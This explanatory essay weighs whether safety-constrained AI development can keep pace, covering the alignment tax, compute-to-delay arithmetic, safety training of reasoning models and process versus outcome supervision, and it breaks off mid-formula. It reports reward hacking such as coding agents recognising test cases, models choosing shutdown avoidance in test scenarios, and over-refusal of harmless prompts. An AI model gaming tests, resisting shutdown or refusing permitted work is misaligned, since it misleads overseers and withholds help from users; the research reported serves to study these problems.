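# Whether controlled AI development can keep pace with less constrained AI systems

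## What would it mean for controlled AI development to keep pace?

Controlled AI development means building AI in steps that people can predict, inspect and halt, with safety conditions on training and use. Less constrained development has fewer such conditions. The two differ in degree, since no large developer works without any checks and none can predict everything its models will do. Both kinds of developer work at or near the frontier, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and they compete for the same customers, chips and researchers.

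Testing a model takes weeks, safety research takes staff and computing power, and a system that needs permission to act gets less done. Controlled development can keep pace if these burdens are small, but if they are large, the developers who accept them fall behind and the most capable systems come from developers who do not.

Keeping pace could mean that a controlled developer reaches each level of capability after a lag (how much later one developer reaches a given capability than another) short enough that customers and governments still have reason to choose its systems. This definition is more useful than a stricter one that requires matching each frontier advance on the day it happens. Whether a short lag stays short or grows is a separate question.

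### How developers build a frontier model, and where control enters

A leading general-purpose AI system now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks. Developers first collect a huge number of examples from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content.

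The next stage is pretraining. The developer runs the data through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks.

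Developers can apply controls before a training run starts. They can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, or scale in stages by training and testing a smaller model before committing to a larger one. They can also refuse to begin until their security and safety methods meet a set standard. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants US law to require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before they use a model internally, and before they sell it.

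Post-training makes the base model usable. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the developer rewards the good ones. The reward can come from human judgements or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

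Control here depends largely on what developers choose to reward. Outcome-based training rewards a model for its final result, however it got there, while process-based training rewards it for steps that a supervisor can check and approve. An outcome usually takes less effort to check than a process, but rewarding outcomes alone also reinforces methods that no supervisor would have approved, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the underlying problem.

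This choice matters more than it once did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Developers now train models to work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before answering. This improves results on hard problems and also lets an inspector see how the model reached its answer, at least as long as the text reflects that process.

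The last step is to build the model into a product. Developers add other software, which can include tools that let the model plan, pursue a goal and act on a computer over many steps, making the system an agent. Controls at this stage include filters on inputs and outputs, limits on what the agent may access, monitoring after release, and human approval for important actions. Approval slows the agent most directly, because it has to wait for a person. No single check catches everything, so developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

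### What "less constrained" covers

A less constrained rival may be another company that tests for fewer dangers, releases sooner, or allows uses that others refuse. It may use much the same technology as its more careful competitors.

"Less constrained" can also describe a training method. Outcome-based training is less constrained than process-based training because supervisors approve the result but not the steps the model took to reach it. A careful company might still use such a method because it works better, and then test the resulting model at length.

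Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, designed quantum circuits in a closed loop. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator returned feedback, and the model tried again with no human input between rounds. Using such loops for AI research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn. Anthropic has announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

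A company can control some parts of AI development tightly and others loosely. It may have long test periods and strict release rules while it trains on outcomes and hands much of its research to its own models. Any claim about how burdensome control is therefore has to specify the constraint, because two more weeks of testing before release is a very different burden from keeping a person in every research loop.

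### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" or "safety tax" for what developers give up to make an AI system behave as intended, compared with building one without that aim. Much of this tax is lost time or performance rather than money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopaedia entry on a forum for AI safety and related subjects, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With a maximal tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the only options are an unaligned system or none. The entry places the real case somewhere in between, which is probably right but leaves the size of the tax almost entirely open.

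The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who framed it in February 2017 as a claim about time. His argument, available on the Alignment Forum as *aligning adds time*, compares two projects with the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would need at least 50 percent more serial time, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is time that extra staff working in parallel cannot shorten.

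Yudkowsky gave specific reasons why a careful project would take longer. It builds monitoring tools, perhaps including a separate AI to inspect the first. It cannot use a huge opaque network in a part of the system that people need to understand. Human reviewers check major decisions, and the rest of the work can go no faster than they do. When something odd happens, the team stops to investigate, while a careless project would try patches until the system ran again. The careful programmers also do by hand some of the work that the careless project leaves to its AI's self-improvement.

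Yudkowsky argued by analogy. NASA has produced almost entirely bug-free code for some projects at, by his account, 100 times the cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These comparisons make it plausible that safety takes longer, but they do little to establish the 50 percent figure, because he drew them mostly from fields where a single failure can be catastrophic. A reader who thinks developers can find and correct AI failures one at a time would choose analogies from fields where failures do less damage, and would arrive at a smaller figure.

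Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, popularised the term "alignment tax" and discussed what people could do about the tax in an April 2020 talk. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to measure it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models of several sizes the same programming problems with and without a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Any drop in score with the prompt counted as the tax. Small models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest did somewhat better. But a prompt is about the mildest intervention available, and Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive ones might still reduce performance.

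### Three kinds of tax, three kinds of competition

Yudkowsky looked at time and Askell and colleagues looked at test scores, so their results do not contradict each other. Around the turn of 2023, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, separated the different burdens of alignment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a variant of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning removed most of the loss. Leike suggested expressing such losses as the extra computing power that the aligned model needs at the time of use to get back to the old level. If it must always answer twice, with the better answer kept, the tax is 100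 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, he put the tax at 40 percent. (Counting only the three additional attempts gives 30 percent.)

A development tax consists of researchers' time, software, computing power, and pay for the people who rate outputs. Leike's admittedly rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have been a smaller fraction of its development cost. But he added that developers tend to assign bigger alignment teams to more expensive models.

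The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between finishing a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3. When Leike later wrote about the tax, he thought three months would be enough for a fairly good model, since his team could reuse code and data. He did not expect the shorter time to last, because at some point more capable models will need alignment techniques that do not yet exist.

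The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already drawn a parallel distinction from the competitor's side. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, called a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as the others or not much later. Which of these matters depends on the contest, and he sketched a future for each:

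- In a race to a system that improves itself very rapidly, the date decides almost everything. A project whose AI is twice as capable at half the price, but arrives 100 days later, loses.
- In a long political struggle between powerful factions, the winner is the side with the best AI advisers. Performance decides, and cheapness matters much less.
- If AI agents spread gradually through the economy over several decades, the designs that combine low cost and high performance come to dominate. A late start hardly matters.

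Kokotajlo offered these as illustrations, not as the futures he thought most likely, but they show why the question of keeping pace has no single answer. A six-week lag would be ruinous in the first case and unnoticeable in the third. A slower contest doesn't always favor careful developers, either. Kokotajlo argued that over decades, small differences in cost and performance can outweigh luck, so even a light permanent tax on aligned systems could push them out. But a contest that is too fast leaves no time to align anything, so he hoped for a pace somewhere in between.

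Developers in today's market for AI models seem to compete mainly on cost and performance, with some advantage to being early. Leike thought that even a 10 percent loss in performance from added controls might be prohibitive in this market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways, so the case shows only a correlation.

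The same tax can be quite bearable when the AI is used for research rather than sold. Suppose a developer uses AI to do the alignment work for its next model, and without the tax this work would cost 1 percent of that model's development budget. A tax of 1,000 percent would add another 10 percent of the budget, for a total of 11 percent. Leike used this example to argue that alignment research could tolerate inefficiencies that would make a commercial product fail, provided that the taxes do not compound from one generation of models to the next. Delay would still be a problem, since alignment research is of little use if it is finished after the system it was meant for.

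### Paying the tax or reducing it

One of Christiano's two responses is to pay, meaning that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Individual developers might do this from conviction. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also includes coordination, meaning arrangements that let a group of developers accept the cost together. Anthropic accepted a cost in time when it put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's leaders have called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not lose out to faster ones.

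The other response is to reduce the tax. Researchers can advance algorithms that are easy to align, so that these mature before the alternatives, or make existing algorithms easier to align. OpenAI reduced the tax by reusing code and data, which cut the time needed from nine months to three, and by mixing pretraining data into InstructGPT's fine-tuning. According to LessWrong's summary of Christiano, the aim is to bring the tax down to a level developers are willing to accept.

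The two responses support each other because accepting a tax of 2 percent takes little willpower and perhaps no agreement between rivals, while a tax of 50 percent would probably require a law. One laboratory can reduce the tax alone, and others can copy the result for free. But as Leike pointed out, a method that adds little overhead for one generation of models may not work on the next.

### Converting computing power into delay

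Expense, lost performance and delay are hard to compare until they are measured in the same unit. A short calculation can convert whatever comes out of the computing budget into days.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that it grows by a factor *g* each year, and that a developer diverts a share *f* of it to safety. A fraction 1 − *f* is left for capability. The developer reaches the level it would otherwise have had after a delay of *d* years, when growth has made up for the missing share:

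(1 − *f*) × *g*^*d* = 1, which gives *d* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

If computing power grows fivefold a year and better methods contribute a factor of three, then *g* = 15. Both growth factors are estimates. Diverting 20 percent causes a delay of ln(1.25)/ln(15) = 0.082 years, or about 30 days. By the same formula, a six-week delay is equivalent to diverting about 27 percent. The right-hand column below shows the result if only computing power grows.

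| Share diverted to safety | Delay if *g* = 15 | Delay if *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 days | 12 days |
| 10% | 14 days | 24 days |
| 20% | 30 days | 51 days |
| 27% | 42 days | 71 days |
| 50% | 93 days | 157 days |
| 90% | 310 days | 522 days |

Faster growth shortens the lag caused by diverting a share of computing power, because the developer makes up the missing share sooner. But it makes a fixed delay set the developer back further, because the rest of the field advances more in the meantime. A six-week delay is equivalent to losing 27 percent of effective compute at *g* = 15 but only 17 percent at *g* = 5.

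The conversion also puts the older estimates on one scale. If safety adds a proportion *s* to the cost of a model, the delay is ln(1 + *s*)/ln(*g*) years. Leike's estimate of 5 to 20 percent for InstructGPT would mean a delay of 7 to 25 days at *g* = 15, if the whole sum could have bought computing power instead. Yudkowsky's estimate is much larger. He claims that a project that takes one year when done carelessly would take at least eighteen months when done carefully. At the same growth rate, effective compute grows nearly fourfold in six months, so a delay of that length is equivalent to diverting 74 percent of compute. People who start from such different estimates will disagree about most other questions in the debate over pace.

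The arithmetic is exact, but it relies on simplifying assumptions. It assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, and that data and skilled staff never run short. It also assumes that safety work adds nothing to capability, which overstates how much capability is lost when that work also improves the product. And it leaves out delays that more computing power cannot make up for, such as waiting for a human reviewer.

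The 27 percent figure also treats the delay as a complete stop, but some work continues during real delays. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it held back its large run, and UA.News reported that Amodei thought this would recover some of the lost time, though by no means all. The six-week delay therefore probably reduced effective compute by less than 27 percent.

The most important assumption is that *g* stays the same for everyone. Under it, a developer that diverts 20 percent every year stays 30 days behind. But better methods come partly from experiments, which use the same chips. If the diverted share comes out of that research, the careful developer's *g* falls and the gap widens each year. The gap also widens if the leader's models speed up only the leader's research.

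## How much capability does safety training cost?

Using chips for safety work delays a developer, and safety training can also leave the finished model worse at mathematics, science or programming. Researchers measure this loss by testing a model before and after safety training. Reported losses range from nothing to two-thirds of the model's score. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers trained the models rather than how safe the models became.

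### Early results on chat models

After Askell and colleagues measured the effect of a prompt, researchers studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in two 2022 papers. In RLHF, a second model learns from people's comparisons to predict which answers they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with versions of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The drops in score that Leike later discussed appeared on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Mixing in pretraining data reduced these drops without making human raters like the answers less.

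The same raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. A customer choosing between them would have seen InstructGPT as an improvement, regardless of the models' scores on reading tests.

InstructGPT's training did not include refusing harmful requests. Anthropic added this to its own training and reported the results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge and language for models of different sizes. Small models scored considerably lower after the training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when they answered without worked examples, and about the same with them. Models already trained on computer code also became better at programming. Bai and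 colleagues warned that extrapolating to large models from work on small ones alone could be misleading.

The loss also depends on how far a developer pushes RLHF. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tracked what a model forgot as it was trained with the InstructGPT approach, and reported that the higher the model scored on human preferences, the more it lost elsewhere. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF, a very simple remedy, gave the best trade-off of those compared.

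These results came from raw models that were poor at following instructions, so almost any training that taught them to answer the question could improve them a lot. The results suggested that the tax was a problem of small models and clumsy training, but a model already trained hard for difficult reasoning has more capability to lose.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are more capable than earlier models but not reliably safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work up to June 2025 and concluded that the leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as earlier models. Developers therefore tend to add a round of safety training after the reasoning training.

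Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this extra round in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs every question with the same short piece of thinking, followed by a refusal. SafeChain, from another group, includes long reasoning before each response.

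The researchers measured capability with AIME 2024 (problems from an American mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they asked the model 1,000 harmful questions and had a separate model judge the replies.

Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4 percent on the three capability tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of the harmful questions. Safety training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but it also cut the capability average to 32.5 percent. On AIME, the model went from 12 correct answers out of 30 to 4. The ordinary chat model it was built from had averaged 40.8 percent, so the safety training erased the entire average gain from reasoning training. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was very large, while the development tax was close to zero because the safety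 training took only ten minutes on eight chips.

Training on SafeChain lowered reasoning scores far less, to an average of 56.3, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the questions. SafeChain's developers had reported that their data could improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found that scores fell on all three tests they used.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPQA with two other 32-billion-parameter models built from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score by only 1 point for the model trained on the outputs of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but that model's share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. For the other model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the score by 8 points, and the share of harmful answers rose slightly. They described the trade-off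 as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. Later studies have challenged this by changing how that stage works.

### Changing fewer weights

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that this is where the damage comes from. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is an established way of making fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the new table is

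*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *B* × *A*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *α* sets the strength of the change. The number *r* is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can take. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000, full fine-tuning can alter 25 million numbers separately. A change of rank 1 is built from only 10,000.

Earlier research had traced refusal to one or a few directions inside a model. This suggests that a small change to the weights should be enough to teach refusal, and that a larger change risks disturbing weights the model uses to reason. But when Xue and Mirzasoleiman fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, the change had an effective rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers.

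They then ran both methods on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using DirectRefusal, the dataset that had caused large losses in capability in the earlier study. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their scores in mathematics, science and programming close to the originals. A rank of 1 was enough. The 14-billion model scored slightly lower in programming and the 8-billion model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7-billion model improved. The short, repetitive refusals in DirectRefusal therefore cannot be the whole cause of the loss of capability.

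Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simplified case, a linear regression with an old task to preserve and a new one to learn. The damage to the old task grows with the rank allowed beyond what the new task needs, and shrinks with the number of dimensions the old task uses. LoRA should then work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability being protected is complex. LoRA did not help when they applied it to a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason, which fits the theory if instruction-following is a simpler ability than reasoning.

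The theory also suggests that the method will help less with behaviours that need a higher-rank change. Refusing is simple to add, but sound judgement over a long piece of independent work may need a change of much higher rank.

### Training on the model's own words

Another explanation is that safety datasets usually contain reasoning written by a different model, and learning to imitate that model's style may disrupt how the model being trained already reasons. Huang and colleagues had suspected this when SafeChain, a dataset written by a DeepSeek model, did so little harm to the DeepSeek-trained model.

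Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the earlier study, rewrite each safety example in its own words. If the new version was too long or commented on the instructions, they kept the original. They then fine-tuned the model on either the original or the rewritten examples, with all other settings the same.

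Without safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the average to 18.5 percent, and training on the rewritten data lowered it to 48.7 percent. With R1-ACT, a dataset that guides the model through an assessment of harm, the average was 21.1 percent for the original data and 42.3 percent for the rewritten data. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, whose examples contain reasoning based on written safety policies, and raised the average from 40.7 to 44.1 percent. The model lost more reasoning ability the further the training text was from its own outputs.

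Rewriting slightly reduced safety. With DirectRefusal, the share of safe replies to WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 98.8 to 91.2 percent. Rewriting also did not recover between 9 and 16 points of the lost capability.

The average scores probably reflect how briefly a model reasons as well as how well, because Xie and colleagues limited thinking and answer combined to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests, the reasoning model scored 28.7 before safety training, half the score of an ordinary chat model of the same size.

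### Removing the conflict during training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, start by defining the tax. Let *J* be a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks. Then

tax = max(0, *J* before safety training − *J* after it)

If a model improves, its tax is zero. Since *J* is an average, a gain in one subject can hide a loss in another.

SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning to train on safety and reasoning problems together. At every step, it computes a gradient for each goal, which is the direction to move the weights to improve at that goal. If the two gradients conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that points against reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining harm to reasoning grows at most with the square of the step size, so it is small when the steps are small. The guarantee covers the reasoning tasks used in training, not every ability a customer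 might care about.

They applied it to models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and to R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. The average score over five tests rose slightly for the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model. For R1 they reported only MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

Sun and colleagues describe the tax as effectively eliminated. That is nearly true on average, but the 7-billion model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Without the gradient correction it scored 32.5, so the correction recovered only about a sixth of the programming loss, though it recovered all of the mathematics loss. The comparison also favors the method, because the model got extra mathematics and programming practice along with the safety training. A stricter test would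 compare it with a model that got the same practice but no safety training.

The tables in the same study are relevant to Anthropic's early finding that larger models lose less capability from safety training. Training on STAR-1 lowered scores by 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 14 billion, so size alone does not seem to eliminate the loss for reasoning models in this range. STAR-1 had lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points, on different tests and with different settings, so the loss measured on one model is a poor guide to the loss on another.

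### Starting in pretraining

All of these methods correct a model after it has learned most of what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier. Web text contains many stories and discussions about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from it how an AI is expected to behave. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added invented documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

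To test the result, the researchers wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. On scenarios for which they had written matching documents, the base model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time without the added text and 9 percent with it. On scenarios without matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. Removing text about AI from the training data helped less, lowering the rate on scenarios with matching documents from 45 to 31 percent.

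The gap was still 34 percent against 9 after ordinary post-training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Across seven capability tests, the unmodified model averaged 49 percent and the model trained with the added documents averaged 45. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, or in a short extra stage at the end, gave an average of 47. Each version was trained only once, using about 20,000 chip-hours, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

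This takes little additional computing power. Adding one percent more training text would delay a developer by less than two days at the 15-fold annual growth rate used earlier, not counting the cost of writing the documents.

### The scores side by side

The table shows average capability scores, in percent, before and after safety training. The last column shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, except for Tice and colleagues, where it shows the share of misaligned choices. The tests differ between studies, so only the change within a row is very informative.

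| Study | Model | Safety training | Capability tests | Capability | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Fine-tuning, DirectRefusal | AIME, GPQA, MATH500 | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4 → 0.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Fine-tuning, SafeChain | Same | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60.4 → 30.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-trained, 32B | Fine-tuning, DirectRefusal | GPQA | 55.6 → 40.4 | 50.7 → 6.3 |
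| Huang and colleagues | LIMO, 32B | Fine-tuning, DirectRefusal | GPQA | 49.5 → 34.9 | 29.5 → 1.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Fine-tuning, DirectRefusal | GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro | 57.8 → 18.5 | 55.1 → 1.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Same data, rewritten by the model | Same | 57.8 → 48.7 | 55.1 → 1.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Fine-tuning, R1-ACT | Same | 57.8 → 21.1 | 55.1 → 40.0 |
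| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Same data, rewritten by the model | Same | 57.8 → 42.3 | 55.1 → 39.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-trained, 1.5B | SAVeR² | AIME, MATH500, two programming tests, MMLU | 45.9 → 47.4 | 44.0 → 2.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-trained, 7B | SAVeR² | Same | 65.5 → 64.8 | 46.8 → 1.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-trained, 14B | SAVeR² | Same | 73.4 → 73.8 | 44.0 → 0.0 |
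| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | SAVeR² | MMLU | 86.6 → 85.3 | 5.4 → 1.2 |
| Tice and colleagues | Own model, 6.9B | Documents about well-behaved AI, throughout pretraining | Seven general tests | 49 → 45 | 34 → 9 |

Leike thought that even a 10 percent loss might be prohibitive for a commercial product. Plain fine-tuning on refusals fails that standard badly, and so does most of the rewritten data. SAVeR² and alignment pretraining meet it, and LoRA appears to. A developer that knows this literature should be able to teach a model to refuse without giving rivals much of an advantage, though each remedy's inventors ran the tests that show it works. SafeChain was reputed to cause no loss of capability, but the first check by another group found one.

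### Refused requests and the cost of filters

A model can keep all its ability and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests, a problem researchers call over-refusal. Sun and colleagues measured it with prompts that look dangerous but are not. Before SAVeR² training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of them. Afterward, it refused 47.7 percent. Adding harmless examples to the training and rewarding the model for answering them reduced this to 22.3 percent, but also lowered the average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1 percent. The safety scores in the study's main comparison match the version trained without those examples, so the model that resisted almost every attack also refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

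Other methods show the same tension. A model trained on STAR-1 wrongly refused 35 percent of the questions in over-refusal tests. A model trained on SafeChain refused only 2 percent, but it was safe on just 59 percent of harmful prompts. The over-refusal tests consist entirely of borderline questions, which are a small part of what people normally ask, so the rates in everyday use would be far lower. Over-refusal matters most to customers in fields such as medicine or computer security, where legitimate questions often sound alarming.

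Developers can also add filters without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that read each prompt and answer and block forbidden content, following a written list of what is allowed. On real traffic, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model. Every request needs this extra computing, so it is a serious expense for a company that sells millions of answers.

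Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a lightweight first check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing power. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent and a fortyfold saving in computing power compared with running a newer, heavier classifier on everything. Because of that baseline, dividing the earlier 23.7 percent overhead by 40 would not give the new overhead, but the overhead still fell a long way in about a year.

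These filters do not change the model's weights, so they do not degrade its answers to the requests they let through. They guard against people who misuse a model, but do much less about a model that goes wrong by itself during a task nobody would think to block.

### What refusal training can tell us about the frontier

Most of these experiments fine-tune a small open model on about a thousand examples, with no other training alongside. Large developers do not work this way. DeepSeek, for example, described a final stage of reinforcement learning for R1 that aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. The worst figures in the table therefore show how much capability careless safety training can remove, but they are a poor estimate of the loss at a leading company. The evidence from very large models is limited to one model and one knowledge test.

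The behaviour being taught, refusal, is also easy to learn. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to get a model to refuse effectively, and they suggest that such training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. Some of the "harmful" requests are mild, such as one of Huang and colleagues' examples, which asks for a swear word in Spanish. The capability lost in activating a known behaviour may be a very poor guide to how much would be lost in teaching one that no dataset yet demonstrates, such as reporting an error that a supervisor would never have found.

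Alignment in autonomous work is harder to test. An agent that runs for hours has to notice when an instruction no longer fits, stay within its permissions, and sometimes stop. None of the capability tests above would measure the time this takes. The scenarios of Tice and colleagues come closest to testing such work, but in each one the model makes a single choice between two written options. The researchers note that their models are too weak for long tasks with tools.

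Their results suggest that training against misuse is a poor substitute for training against misalignment. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI became slightly more misaligned after standard post-training, whose safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or offensive requests. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between those examples and the risks they were testing, such as deception and power-seeking. A developer could therefore accept the full loss of capability from refusal training and still have most of the work of making autonomous agents safe left to do.

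## What does it cost to keep training and reasoning open to inspection?

Hours of a model's independent work are harder to check than a refusal. A developer can reward only methods that a supervisor understands, but this limits what the model can discover. Alternatively, the developer can let the model find its own methods and read its reasoning as it works, but this takes extra computing power and helps only while the reasoning stays readable.

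### Rewarding results or rewarding steps

Outcome-based training reinforces every step in a successful attempt, even steps that did not help. Because it also reinforces steps no one had thought of before, a model can find strategies its designers did not foresee.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that calculates delivery dates. It could make the standard repair, which is difficult to get right. It could write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected dates. Or it could use an unusual method that works better but would be hard for a reviewer to follow. The figures below are invented.

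| Strategy | Passes the tests | Reviewer approves the steps | Works for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard repair | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Recognising the test cases | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Unusual method | 80% | 30% | 80% |

If the developer rewards the agent for passing tests, training pushes it towards recognising the test cases, and customers get a program that doesn't work. If the developer rewards approved steps, the agent settles on the standard repair, which works 60 percent of the time. Process-based training therefore prevents the cheating but loses the 20 percentage points that the unusual method would have added.

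The result changes if the developer improves the tests by keeping some cases secret. Cheating then no longer raises the score, and outcome-based training finds the unusual method. Process-based training is therefore at the greatest disadvantage where tests are reliable and good solutions look strange to reviewers. The disadvantage is smallest where tests are easy to fool and reviewers already know what good work looks like.

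### Early comparisons in mathematics

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding final answers with rewarding reasoning steps on primary-school word problems. Rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers and needed less human labelling, but some of those answers came from faulty reasoning. To fix this, the researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0 percent to 3.4 percent.

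Process supervision did better on final answers too when Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one reward model on final answers and another on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When each model chose among many candidate solutions, the one trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78 percent of problems, against 72 percent for the one trained on answers. Unlike a label on the final answer, a label on a step shows where a solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues called the result a negative alignment tax, since the more inspectable method also performed better.

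That result is encouraging but narrow. People can judge every step of a school or competition problem, but not every step of a month of software development. Lightman and colleagues also tested how well reward models choose among finished solutions, so we can learn little from their comparison about what a model might discover during long training against each reward.

### Approving a plan before its results arrive

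In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar and colleagues tried to stop multi-step reward hacking while keeping much of the benefit of outcome rewards. In this kind of hacking, an agent uses an early action to set up an undeserved reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action at step *t* credit for everything that follows. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, the agent learns to maximise

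*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)

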